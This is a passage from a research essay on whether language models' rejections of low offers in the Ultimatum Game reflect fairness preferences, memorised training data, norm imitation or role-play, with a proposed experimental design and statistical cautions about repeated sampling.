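Some researchers estimate the parameters of the Fehr–Schmidt formula directly from a model's choices, where α measures dislike of being behind and β dislike of being ahead. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, did this for models that are now mainly of historical interest, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and the Llama 2 family. They first tested whether each model could calculate both players' earnings, and analysed the play of only the six out of nine that passed. They then ran each situation 100 times and estimated α from responses and β from offers.

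Most of the language models had a lower α and a higher β than people. LLaMa 2 13B rejected every offer, which gave it an α too large to fit on the chart. This is weak evidence of envy, because a model that outputs "reject" regardless of the offer would get the same score. The Fehr–Schmidt model also implies that everyone accepts an equal split, so if the offers included one, no value of α could explain all the refusals.

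Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, found a similar imbalance in Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google. They used sums of only 2 to 10 units with whole-unit offers, and defined Gemma's threshold as the lowest offer it accepted more than half the time. Gemma accepted practically any positive offer, yet they put its α at about 0.454 and described its fairness concerns as moderate.

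The size of the units could account for most of that figure. Suppose a responder accepts 1 unit out of *N*. Its threshold as a share is at most 1/*N*, and putting this into α = *s*/(1 − 2*s*) gives

α = (1/*N*) / (1 − 2/*N*) = 1/(*N* − 2)

α is 0.5 for a sum of 4 units and 0.125 for 10 units. It averages 0.34 over sums from 3 to 10 units. The formula doesn't work for 2 units, because 1 unit is already half. A player who cared only about money would get the same scores, since it too would accept 1 unit. The experiment never offered anything between zero and one unit, so the calculation gives only an upper limit on α, and Gemma's true α could be zero.

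Corazzini and colleagues derived their estimate of β, about 0.542, from average offers. These offers were close to half, so they can't determine β precisely, and the third digit has no real meaning. Shaked made the same criticism of Fehr and Schmidt's own estimates.

#### Converting a threshold into α

The same formula turns any minimum acceptable offer below one half into an α. DeepSeek's average minimum in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment was 16.5%, and Mistral's was 46.7%:

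0.165 / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.25

0.467 / (1 − 0.934) ≈ 7

The calculation doesn't depend on what produced the threshold. DeepSeek would get an α of 0.25 whether it stated 16.5% because it weighs its share against the gap between the players or because its training data contains many reports that people refuse less than a fifth. A model that demanded nothing in two-thirds of its runs and half the sum in the rest would average 16.7% and also get 0.25, although none of its answers fits that α.

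DeepSeek's α of 0.25 doesn't describe its play at any particular stake either. The minimum offer it accepts falls from about 24% at $10 to about 4% at $10,000, which would mean that α, which is supposed to be fixed, falls from 0.45 to 0.04.

Mistral's figure is also unstable. As the threshold approaches one half, the denominator approaches zero, so small differences in the answers produce large differences in α. A threshold of 45% gives an α of 4.5, and one of 49% gives 24.5. At 50% α has no finite value, and at 60% it is −3, which would mean the model preferred being behind. Mistral's answers varied considerably from run to run, so an α of 7 mostly reflects where its average happened to fall.

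#### Whether the numbers predict anything

A parameter is more useful if it explains choices better than its rivals do or predicts choices in another game. Dodivers and Rafaï (2025) found in *Uncovering the Fairness of AI* that altruism explained ChatGPT-4o's Dictator Game choices better than inequality aversion did. In an ordinary Dictator Game, an altruist and someone averse to inequality may both give half. But if giving more than half cost the giver little and helped the other player a lot, only the altruist would have a reason to do it.

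In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested prediction across games. They estimated models' preferences from 15 standard preference tests, and separately from three games about shared costs and resources. Each model played 24 characters with different priorities, such as their own payoff, equality or the environment.

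They also estimated how a model might depart from its own preferences, for instance by planning only one step ahead, repeating its last action or occasionally choosing at random. Researchers who don't account for such errors can mistake them for preferences. In the Ultimatum Game, a responder that wanted only money but answered at random in 40% of runs would reject a fifth of all positive offers, including equal splits. A researcher who fitted only α would have to attribute some of those rejections to a dislike of being behind.

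Preferences estimated from the standard tests did not consistently predict what the models did in the games. Estimates from one game had some predictive value in the others, which suggests that some patterns in the models' behavior carry over between strategic situations, at least while the models play an assigned character. None of the three games lets a player refuse an offer, so it is unknown whether estimates made this way would predict rejections in the Ultimatum Game.

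## Whether training data can be ruled out as the source

A language model gets all its dispositions from training, so no experiment can show that its refusals are independent of training data. Researchers can still ask whether a model refuses low offers because it is recalling text that says people refuse them in the Ultimatum Game. They call this problem contamination, meaning that a test, or published results on it, appeared in the training data.

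### Why this game is a hard case

Training data is harder to rule out for the Ultimatum Game than for a mathematics exam, where a model would need to have been trained on those particular questions. The game's main result is that people usually refuse less than about a fifth of the money. Textbooks and papers have put that one-sentence result in many different ways since 1982, so a developer couldn't remove it by deleting copies of one document. The game is also hard to disguise, because any complete description has to mention a proposed division, a choice to accept or refuse it, and the loss of everything after a refusal.

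The more detailed human results, such as those of Blount and of Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, are public too. Most people in those experiments hadn't read about them beforehand, but a model that reproduced the results might have been trained on descriptions of them.

*Sparks of Rationality* raises this worry about its own finding that induced sadness and disgust make most models refuse more often, as they do people. But other results in the paper show that a human pattern's fame alone isn't enough to make a model reproduce it. People usually ask more to sell a mug they own than they would pay to buy it, and economists have written about this "endowment effect" for decades. All the models tested showed the reverse. On average, the small open model Qwen3-4B asked $5.17 to sell an item and would pay $7.89 for it. Anger makes people less generous towards welfare recipients, but it often made the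 models more generous. Researchers therefore have to test for recall rather than assume it whenever a model's choices match a well-known result.

### Asking the model what it knows

The simplest test is to ask a model for a game's instructions. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, write out the instructions for two economic games, 100 times each. In the beauty contest, players try to guess a set fraction of the average guess. In the 11–20 money request game, which dates only from 2012, each player asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus 20 more for asking exactly one shekel less than the other player. The models gave the beauty contest's instructions correctly 75–100% of the time and those of the 11–20 game almost never.

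The models' performance was divided in the same way. Earlier studies had found that models reason about as deeply as people in the beauty contest, or more deeply. In the 11–20 game, people most often ask for 17, but every model except GPT-3.5 tended to ask for 19 or 20. Gao and colleagues suspect that memorised text accounts for much of the human-like play in famous games.

This comparison is suggestive, but the two games differ in more than how well known they are. Some models got the rules of the 11–20 game wrong, and both Claude models treated asking for one shekel more than the other player, instead of one less, as the way to earn the bonus. When a model gets the rules of a game wrong, its poor play is weak evidence that it plays other games from memory.

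Better evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately exposed to published results. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could consult the paper that introduced the 11–20 game, their choices moved closer to people's. After further training on the human answers and reasons in that paper, GPT-4o made choices that were statistically indistinguishable from people's. Exposure to published results can therefore produce human-like play in a game that models otherwise play quite differently from people. Every current model has presumably already been exposed to published Ultimatum Game results.

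Testing whether a model can recite the instructions doesn't establish whether training data influenced its play, because it may have absorbed the result without being able to recite the instructions, or be able to recite them without using them. Almost any current assistant can describe the Ultimatum Game, so asking about it would exclude very little. Bin Tareaf therefore asks the model, in a separate session, to name the game from its instructions, then adds the name to the prompt and checks whether the model's play changes. A change would show that the name brings in something the rules alone did not. If nothing changes, the model may already have recognised the game, or it may not be using what it has read.

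### Changing the name, the story and the payoffs

Many experimenters leave out the game's name. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the prompts never mention prisoners or the name of the game, and players choose between blue and yellow. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) also leaves out the Ultimatum Game's name, but its prompts still call the players a proposer and a responder, and they ask the responder for a "minimum acceptable offer", a phrase that hardly occurs outside the literature on this game. Polachek's prompt also left out the name, and DeepSeek-R1 still recognised the game.

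Changing the payoffs is more effective, because the published answer may no longer fit. The altruism paper includes a Dictator Game in which the dictator starts with $100 and every dollar given up becomes four dollars for the other player. A dictator who repeats the usual answer and gives up $50 keeps $50, while the other player gets $200. A dictator who wants equal payoffs gives up only $20, leaving both with $80. A dictator who wants the largest total gives up everything. In the ordinary game, repeating the usual answer and wanting equal payoffs both lead to a gift of $50, so nobody could tell them apart.

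Bin Tareaf altered the Ultimatum Game. The players divide 100 points, but a responder who rejects an offer receives 40. A responder who wants the most points should now refuse anything below 40, whereas one who follows the published pattern would accept most offers of 30 or more. The proposer was a copy of the same model, so if it always offered half, the responder would never see an offer on which these two strategies differ. Bin Tareaf therefore presented responders with nine fixed offers from 10 to 50 points, 20 times each, under the ordinary rules and the altered ones. Under the altered rules, only the offers of 30, 33 and 37 distinguish a model that has learned that people refuse less than 30% from one that follows the payoffs.

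All twelve models could run on a single consumer graphics card. The results place nine of them as follows.

| Acceptance threshold once rejecting paid 40 points | Models |
|---|---|
| Moved to where the payoffs put it | 1 |
| Moved part of the way | 2 |
| Moved in the wrong direction | 2 |
| Appeared for the first time, but at the usual human level | 1 |
| None under either set of rules | 3 |

The only model that adjusted fully was also the only one trained to reason before answering. The clearest case of recall is the model whose threshold appeared at the human level. It had no threshold under the ordinary rules, but when the payoffs gave it a reason to refuse some offers, it refused the ones people refuse in the standard game. Bin Tareaf points out that an overall rejection rate would not have distinguished any of these cases.

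A model that passes this test is working from the payoffs rather than reciting its training data, but it need not care about fairness. Suppose the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection. At an offer of 40, accepting gives the responder 40 points and leaves it 20 behind the proposer, while rejecting gives it 40 points and leaves it 40 ahead. A selfish responder is indifferent between the two, so its threshold is 40. A responder that minds being behind exactly twice as much as being ahead has the same threshold, because being 20 points behind feels as bad to it as being 40 points ahead. If it minded being ahead less than half as much as being behind, it would hold out for more than 40.

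*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason rather than merely remember. Its evidence is that models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments adapted to unfamiliar opponents, developed recognisably different styles and explained their moves. Adapting to unfamiliar opponents is good evidence in long games, because no published text could contain the right reply to every sequence of moves. This reasoning does not apply to a single round of the Ultimatum Game, where the responder makes one choice that thousands of papers describe. Differences in style are weaker evidence, because two models can remember different things or receive different post-training.

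### Models trained on text older than the game

A model trained only on text from before the first Ultimatum Game experiment could not have memorized its results, and several such models now exist. Talkie, one of the largest, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1930, including books, newspapers and case law. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes the smaller TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens dating from 1700 to 1913.

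Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1913 is no substitute. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge only indirectly connected to the question.

Later text can also leak into the training data of genuine historical models. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie can name the American president of 1936, although its training text was supposed to end in 1930. Scanned books carry modern library stamps and catalogue notes, and filters miss some of them. A fact about a president is much more likely to get in this way than a description of a bargaining experiment, so this kind of leak probably matters little here.

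Post-training is a more serious concern. A historical model needs some of it to hold a conversation, and developers usually get the examples or feedback from a modern model, which could pass on its own generosity. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by building every answer in their training examples from a document written before 1914, using only words from the source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand examples. An experimenter could avoid the problem altogether by having the version without post-training complete a short story, as Aher's team did with Mr. Wagner and Ms. Huang.

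If such a model continued the story with a refusal far more often when the offer was two shillings out of ten than when it was five, the result would rule out recall of any experiment. It would still leave norm imitation as a possible explanation, because the old texts are full of quarrels over fair shares. TypewriterLM's training data includes 193 million tokens of parliamentary debate and 39 million from trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, as well as novels and sermons.

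If the model did not refuse low offers, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might not be capable enough to follow the rules. On a standard set of easy science questions, where guessing gives about 25%, TypewriterLM scores 43% and Talkie 56%, against 77% for the modern Qwen3-4B. The experimenter would first have to check that the model correctly answers what each player receives after a rejection.

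Comparing a historical model with a modern one has a similar weakness. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a historical one only in the date at which its training text ends. If Talkie accepted $2 and GPT-5.5 refused it, the cause could equally be what GPT-5.5 had read about the game, its size, or its post-training. Yakura's team paired these two models in an experiment in which 240 people tried to predict how a model would judge morally disputed situations. The researchers attribute any difference to the whole model, not to the date alone.

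### Before and after post-training

Developers of open models often release versions from before and after post-training. If only the later version refuses low offers, post-training brought out the refusals. If both versions refuse them, the pattern was already present before post-training, when the model had only learned to continue text.

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well the two versions in each of 120 such pairs predict people's choices. The human data came from games with several rounds, including a bargaining game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrinks with every delay. For each offer a person had accepted or rejected, the researchers recorded the probability that each model assigned to either answer. The earlier version predicted people better in 75 of 79 usable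 pairs in the bargaining game, and in 213 of 235 comparisons across all four kinds of game.

The advantage did not come from the prompt format. It shrank but remained large, at about five to one, when both versions received the same plain text or the same chat format. It also persisted when the models were told to take a fair-minded or a selfish point of view. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pulls a model towards behaviour people approve of and away from the bluffing and retaliation they actually engage in.

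In games with a single round, the later versions were the better predictors by about four to one. Their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, which also describes people's choices fairly well in the games tested. The Ultimatum Game also has one round, but people who refuse offers depart from the selfish play that backward induction predicts. The study's two findings therefore suggest different answers for the Ultimatum Game, and neither shows which version would better predict a refusal of $2.

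The study also measured the models' predictions, not their own play. To learn about a model's own refusals, a researcher would have to put both versions in the responder's position. Even then, their answers would not be directly comparable, because the later version answers as an assistant, while the earlier one's "reject" is a guess about what the person in the story would do.

Claude 3 Opus justified some of its high requests in the 11–20 game as fairer to the other player. Gao and colleagues attribute this to training on human feedback, which is plausible, but they tested only the finished model. The model might have given the same explanation before that training, and comparing the two versions could settle the question.

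Even a clear difference between the versions before and after post-training would show only when the refusals appeared, not why the model refuses. Post-training could make the model care about fair treatment. It could also teach the model to answer questions about experiments by drawing on what it had read about them. In that case, the refusals would still be recall, even if they first appeared after post-training.

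### Looking inside a model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it decides. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* does this for Llama 3.3 with a sparse autoencoder, a second and much smaller network that translates the model's activity into a list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature tends to respond to one kind of text, and another model, Claude, labeled the features after reading text that activated them. The autoencoder covers one of Llama's 80 layers and has 65,536 features.

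When Llama 3.3 played the responder, the three most active features concerned payoffs in social situations, game theory, and the language of offers and counteroffers. A less active one was labeled "Descriptions of experimental procedures and participant tasks in research studies". The prompt had named the game, so these features don't show that the model recognized the famous experiment without being told. A feature for game theory would probably respond to the name whether the model accepted or rejected the offer. Repeating the measurement with a disguised prompt would be more informative.

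The fact that a feature is active also doesn't show that it affects the model's decisions. To find out whether knowledge of research drives the refusals, the researchers could have suppressed the feature for experimental procedures and counted how many refusals remained. Their method allows this, but their only intervention in the Ultimatum Game was to amplify a feature for altruism, which was not among the ten most active features when the model played normally.

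#### A measure that presupposes its answer

The paper's other method is a probe, a simple statistical formula meant to estimate a trait from the model's internal activity. To train it, the researchers had the model respond to many offers, then labelled each acceptance "high altruism" and each refusal "low altruism". The probe correctly classified 82% of new cases from the preference games.

The researchers decided what a refusal means when they chose the label. The probe would give a low altruism score to a person who refuses $2 because they want fair treatment, and a high score to someone who accepts every offer out of greed. If the researchers had labelled refusals "high fairness" instead, they would have obtained the same formula with the signs reversed and the same accuracy, and could have reported finding a preference for fairness inside the model.

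The probe may be detecting the size of the offer rather than a trait. The prompt states the size, and the model's choice depends mostly on it, so a formula that only detected large offers would also classify most cases correctly. One of the paper's own results also fits the altruism label poorly. When the researchers used the probe to push the model into demanding larger offers, which should count as less altruistic, the average altruism score rose.

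#### Six worked examples

The same paper contains a more useful experiment on how easily Llama 3.3 picks up a threshold from text. The researchers placed six invented examples before the question, each with a different offer, some reasoning and a decision. The model began to accept at about 40 tokens out of 100 when all six examples ended in rejection, and at about 10 when all six ended in acceptance. Mixed sets gave thresholds in between.

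The same technique hardly affected the model's attitude to risk. Whether the examples were cautious or bold, the model gave up a certain 50 tokens for an even chance of a larger prize once that prize reached about 100 tokens. Its threshold for refusing an offer was evidently much easier to change than its willingness to gamble.

If six examples can move the threshold from 10 tokens to 40, the far larger number in the training data could plausibly have set it. This makes recall more credible but doesn't prove it, since text in the prompt usually affects a model more directly than text in its training data. The result is also some evidence against a stable preference. What others accept might well influence a fair-minded person, but probably not enough to make them accept a tenth of the money after reading about six strangers who accepted their offers.

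### What agreement with people would have to rest on

Social scientists face a related problem when they want to use models in place of human participants. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) say that justifying this substitution requires, among other things, that the model was not trained on any of the situations to which the researcher wants to generalise. If it was trained on the tested situations but not the others, its success on the tested ones will exaggerate how well it does elsewhere.

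Researchers rarely check whether they can rule out training data as the source of a model's responses. In a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, only one used situations that were new to the models. Hullman and colleagues see three ways to rule out training data: train a model oneself, use one whose training data is public, or study situations that arose after the training data ends. The first two usually exclude the strongest commercial models, because their makers publish a cut-off date but not the data. The third cannot be used with the standard Ultimatum Game, which is older than any of these models.

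They also describe a way around the requirement. A researcher lists every version of interest, for example each combination of pot, offer, rejected alternative and source of the offer, then draws a random sample and collects human answers for it. The researcher uses part of the sample to choose the best prompt and the rest to measure how well the model predicts people. The estimate is valid for the whole list even if the model has memorised some versions, because the sample contains familiar and unfamiliar ones in about the same proportions as the list.

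Testing a model on a representative sample of Ultimatum Game versions is enough for a researcher who wants to predict how people would behave. A researcher asking whether the model has a preference for fairness also needs to know why its answers match people's, since it could predict every version correctly from memory. For that purpose, the versions least likely to be in its training data are more useful than a representative sample.

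Treatments that have no effect on people can also help. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in psychology and management, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. The models may have been giving the result a reader would expect from each experiment's description. If so, a model that refuses low offers because the set-up suggests it should will probably also react to details that human responders ignore.

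## A set of games that could tell fairness from imitation

If a model refuses $2 out of $10 in the standard prompt, it might be objecting to the split or repeating what it has read about such splits. Researchers can narrow down the explanation by changing one feature of the game at a time, provided they write down beforehand what each explanation predicts. Such a test could have six steps, each keeping the low offer at a fifth of the total. People refuse that share about half the time, so the refusal rate has room to rise or fall.

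### Six steps

The test starts by hiding the game in an unfamiliar setting. Suppose an archive is about to close and will release 40 more scanned letters to two readers, a model that needs them to answer its user's question and a historian who needs them for a book. The historian has filed a plan that gives her 32 letters and the model 8. If the model countersigns the plan by noon, both get their letters. Otherwise the archive releases none. The payoffs match an 8–2 split, but the prompt doesn't mention money or a proposer, or use the words "accept" or "reject". The letters should be real, so that a model that declines has to answer the question without them.

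Researchers would need many such scenarios, written separately about different goods, such as hours on a drilling rig or berths on a ferry. In separate sessions, they would ask the model what each side receives if it declines, and whether the situation resembles any experiment it knows. They need the second question because a model can recognise the game without its name, as DeepSeek-R1 did. They would also run the ordinary prompt that names the game for comparison.

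The next step is to write ten neutral wordings of each scenario, with the option to decline listed first in half of them. All ten should be in one language, since Sinha and colleagues found that changing only the language shifted offers and acceptances. *Sparks of Rationality* averages its results over several wordings, which hides how much the results differ between them. Researchers should report the range across wordings and check that it is at most half as large as the effect of a change that bears on fairness.

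The third and fourth steps make two changes that do bear on fairness. One change has the archive's computer draw the division at random instead of letting the historian choose it. Blount's participants demanded much less when the division was random. The other change lets the historian keep her 32 letters whether or not the model signs, so by declining the model gives up only its own 8. People refuse less often in this impunity game, though experimenters disagree about how much less. Applying neither change, either one, or both gives four versions of every scenario, and the table shows which motives could lead a player to decline in each.

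| | Declining costs the historian her letters | The historian keeps her letters |
|---|---|---|
| She chose the division | Reciprocity, inequity aversion, spite or pride | Pride |
| Chance set the division | Inequity aversion or spite | None of these |

If a model still declines when chance set the division and the historian keeps her letters, it is probably confused or following a rule against unequal splits. The refusal rate in that version is a useful baseline for the other three. To separate inequity aversion from spite, researchers could let the model divide the letters itself without a countersignature, much as Brañas-Garza's team used the Dictator Game.

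In the fifth step, the prompt states what the user wants. In one version, the user wants as many letters as possible and cares about nothing else. In another, the user would rather go without than agree to a one-sided deal. The prompt must state this because researchers can't assume that users want every offer accepted. The Americans whom Niszczota and Antoniou surveyed did not object to a model refusing on someone's behalf. A model that only serves its user should sign in the first version and decline in the second. A fair-minded model might also sign in the first, since the user would bear the loss if it refused, so signing there doesn't count against fairness.

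The last step is a negotiation of up to five rounds over the same letters. A script plays the historian and never offers more than 8 letters. The model loses nothing by declining in the first four rounds, because the historian will propose another plan. If it declines in the fifth, it loses all its letters, so only a refusal in that round is comparable to one in the Ultimatum Game.

The next table shows how often each explanation predicts that the model will reject an offer of a fifth of the total. Role-play means playing a helpful assistant, since the prompt assigns no other character. Acceptance-seeking means trying to reach an agreement for its own sake.

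| Version | Fairness | Recall | Norm imitation | Role-play | Acceptance-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, game named | Often | Often | Often | Seldom | Seldom |
| Unnamed game, unfamiliar setting | Often | Seldom | Often | Seldom | Seldom |
| Neutral rewordings | Often in all | More often if the wording gives the game away | Often in all | Seldom | Seldom |
| Chance sets the division | Less often | Seldom | Less often | Seldom | Seldom |
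| Declining doesn't hurt the other side | Less often | Seldom | Less often | Seldom | Seldom |
| User wants only the most letters | Less often | Seldom | Less often | Seldom | Seldom |
| User resents one-sided deals | Often | Seldom | Often | Often | Seldom |
| Last round of a negotiation | Often | Seldom | Often | Seldom | Seldom |

The predictions for recall assume that the model doesn't recognise the game once it is disguised. Fairness and norm imitation have the same entry in every row because a model that had learned people's norms from their writing could adjust to all of these changes. The test can therefore provide evidence against recall, role-play and acceptance-seeking, but it can't distinguish a fairness preference from norm imitation.

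### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a model faces the low offer once in each of 20 separately written scenarios and declines 9 times. Suppose also that fairness predicts a refusal rate of 50% in these scenarios and recall predicts 10%, because a model that doesn't recognise the game would decline only by mistake. The probability of getting 9 refusals and 11 acceptances in one particular order is then

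fairness: 0.5⁹ × 0.5¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷

recall: 0.1⁹ × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰

Dividing the first number by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 3,000 in favour of fairness over recall. The number of possible orders is the same for both explanations, so it cancels out. Someone who had thought recall was a hundred times as likely as fairness should now think fairness is about thirty times as likely as recall.

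In the standard prompt, fairness and recall both predict that the model will refuse 50% of low offers. If it refuses 9 of 20, that result is equally probable under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the data favour neither. The same holds for fairness and norm imitation in the 20 new scenarios if norm imitation also predicts 50% in all of them. The result that counts heavily against recall then doesn't change how likely norm imitation is relative to fairness.

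The ratio of 3,000 depends heavily on the 10% prediction. If recall predicted 20%, the ratio would be about 22, and at 30% it would be about 2.5, which is hardly evidence. Researchers therefore have to fix this prediction before they see the results. They could base it on how often the model declines when chance sets the division and declining hurts nobody.

Which scenarios the model declined also matters. Suppose it declined in 9 of the 20 and recognised the game in 6. Recall and fairness both predict a 50% rate of declining in those 6, so only the other 14 can distinguish them. If the model declined in 3 of the 6 and 6 of the 14, the data would still favour fairness by about 140 to 1. If it declined in all 6 and in 3 of the 14, they would favour recall by about 5 to 1.

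### What a thousand samples are worth

A researcher could easily run each of the 20 scenarios 50 times and report 1,000 answers. If the model declined 450 times and the researcher treated every answer as independent, the likelihood ratio would be a number with about 175 digits. That would greatly overstate the evidence, because the extra runs add no new scenarios. If the model always declines in 9 scenarios and always signs in the other 11, the 49 repeat runs of each scenario add no information to the first.

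*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that a model's repeated answers in fresh sessions may be independent draws from its range of outputs, but they aren't independent in the way that different people's answers are, because they all come from the same parameters and training. Analysing them as though each came from a separate participant is a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies the term to studies that do this.

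*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values in language models, cites a standard correction from survey sampling. If the answers come in clusters of *n*, and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster, the sample is worth its nominal size divided by

1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

With 20 scenarios run 50 times each, *n* is 50. The 1,000 answers are worth about 170 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, about 39 if ρ is 0.5, and 20 if ρ is 1. Many models give nearly the same answer every time, so ρ can be close to 1.

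The number of observations in a study therefore depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A thousand runs of one prompt measure very precisely how often one model declines that prompt. A claim about how the model treats low offers in general requires counting scenarios, and a claim about language models as a class requires counting models, however many times each one answers. *GYROval* cites guidance that calls for about 50 clusters. It warns that with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests designed to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. Models from one developer probably also resemble one another, which reduces the effective number of models further.

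Even with 20 scenarios, a refusal rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, compared with about 10 for 100 scenarios. Running 100 scenarios in ten wordings, ten times in each of the four versions, would take 40,000 calls, which is feasible given that Affonso collected 826,990 decisions. Some researchers already use the right unit of analysis. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) reports four bargaining experiments that took 1,644 model calls, but it bases its conclusions on paired games.

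A study's findings can depend on whether it analyses games individually or accounts for similarities among them. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 bargaining games, ten for each of 270 combinations of model, assigned personality and reasoning method. Some prompts asked the models to reason about their own or the other player's beliefs and aims. When Yadav and colleagues counted every game separately, eight effects of the reasoning method were statistically significant. When they accounted for the similarity of games within each combination, only one of the eight remained significant. Most effects of the assigned personality remained significant, so the study provides much clearer evidence that models follow an instruction to be greedy or fair than that reasoning about the other player makes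 them more human.

### From a single choice to a negotiation

Even a sound result about single choices might be a poor guide to how a model negotiates. The evidence that laboratory games predict people's behavior elsewhere is mixed. Groups in the small-scale societies Henrich studied often played much as they behaved in daily life, but a person's refusals did little to predict their altruism outside the laboratory or their cooperation in other games. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that a model's refusals will carry over to other settings.

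Yadav and colleagues ran games in which two players had up to five rounds to divide $10. The game ended when a player accepted a proposal. A refusal led to a new proposal, and both players got nothing if the fifth one failed. The prompts told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless, so the results show how models act out an assigned role. The main experiment used six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, all now well behind the frontier. Fair players always reached agreement with each other, nearly always in the first round and on an equal split. Greedy proposers chose a greedy opening strategy in 896 of 899 games but got only 60–64% of the money on average. The researchers had expected at least 70%, based on human experiments. They suggest that training for cooperation keeps models from acting as greedily as they are told to, although they did not compare models before and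 after such training.

Yadav and colleagues' results for newer models point to a simpler explanation, that fair responders held out until greedy proposers offered half. They ran ten games per condition with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and two others. When a greedy Claude Opus 4.8 faced a fair responder, each side ended up with $5. But by their own scores, the greedy proposers opened by claiming at least 70%, and the two sides agreed only in the fifth round. Against selfless responders, greedy proposers took about 90% in the first round. The proposers were evidently greedy enough, although Yadav and colleagues interpret the $5 split as a failure to act greedily.

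Responders lost nothing by rejecting offers before the fifth round, and the proposer had always conceded by then. No fair responder in these games had to choose between a low final offer and nothing, so a patient but selfish responder could have played the same way. Playing against a scripted historian who never improves her offer would force the model to make that choice.

When the prompt gave no instructions about how to reason and a selfless Claude Opus 4.8 offered the whole $10, the fair responder typically refused the offer round after round, then took the full amount near the end. The responder followed the instruction to be fair while it could refuse without losing money, and abandoned that instruction when refusing would have left both players with nothing.

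An older study, *Simulating Strategic Reasoning* (Sreedhar and Chilton, 2024), includes a similar written plan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played five rounds with $1 at stake in each. In one published example, a fair responder planned to refuse anything under 40 cents but to consider accepting 30 cents in the last round if the proposer hadn't offered enough by then. A fairness standard would not drop in the last round, so this is a bargaining position. Separate agents played as people are expected to in 88% of simulations, compared with 50% when a single model wrote both sides, which is a good reason to keep the two sides separate in any negotiation test.

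Preference tests may also fail to predict how a model plays, as Abels and colleagues found with games about shared costs and resources. They used three open models (Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, with 27 to 31 billion parameters), and the games lasted one to five rounds. With no assigned character, all three models gave another player's payoff about as much weight as their own in the tests, but almost none in the games. Planning for later rounds can't explain the difference, because even in the final round every model took more for itself than its test answers predicted, in all three games.

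In these models, a dislike of unequal payoffs explained little in either setting. But when Abels and colleagues assigned characters who cared only about equality, the models' choices in the games implied an average weight on equality of 0.98, with 1 as the target. A fairness preference that a prompt assigns can therefore carry over between games far better than the models' own apparent generosity does. (The formula uses a single number for inequality in both directions, so a player who hates being behind and enjoys being ahead could also score close to zero.)

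Some evidence suggests that models behave consistently across bargaining games. In Affonso's study, Anthropic's models, which made fairly generous offers in the Ultimatum Game, claimed only 32–41% in the Nash demand game, where two players each name a share and get nothing if the claims add up to more than the total. The newest OpenAI models, which had offered less, claimed more. However, these results are averages for whole families of models, and caution can explain the offers and claims as well as fairness can. The results also don't show whether a model that refuses $2 in a single round would refuse it at the end of a negotiation.

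People also seem to bargain differently once a negotiation has a history. Shapira and colleagues compared how well language models predicted human bargaining before and after post-training. The post-trained model predicted first-round decisions better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32, but from the second round on, the base model did better in 82 pairs and the post-trained model in only 4. The researchers attribute the reversal to reciprocity and retaliation, which depend on earlier rounds. A model that closely resembles people in a one-shot game may therefore resemble them much less by the second round of a longer one.

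Judging a negotiation requires more than the final split. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents based on GPT-4o earned about as much as people did, but people tended to trade within limits set by fairness, while the models made concessions to get their proposals accepted. In the last step of the test, researchers should therefore record every proposal and refusal, as well as how many letters each player ends up with.

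### When the test itself becomes training data

One objection is that publishing such a test would spoil it. Later models would train on the archive scenario, the table of predictions and any discussion of the right answers. A model could then decline the historian's plan and sign the random one because its training text included the claim that a fair-minded player would do so.

Publication can't affect models whose training data had already been collected, so their results would stand. For later models, researchers could publish the procedure for generating scenarios and keep the scenarios private. Shapira and colleagues used 2,416 one-shot games that other researchers had generated by a procedure, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer to each. But they point out that training data contains plenty about the basic structures behind those games. A model could therefore still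 recognise the type of problem when the goods and numbers are new, even though it couldn't recall a particular answer.

Researchers could also publish half of the scenarios and hold back the rest. If a later model gave the fair-minded pattern of answers only in the published half, recall would be the best explanation. If it gave the pattern in both halves, it might prefer fairness or might have learned the general rule that the test rewards.

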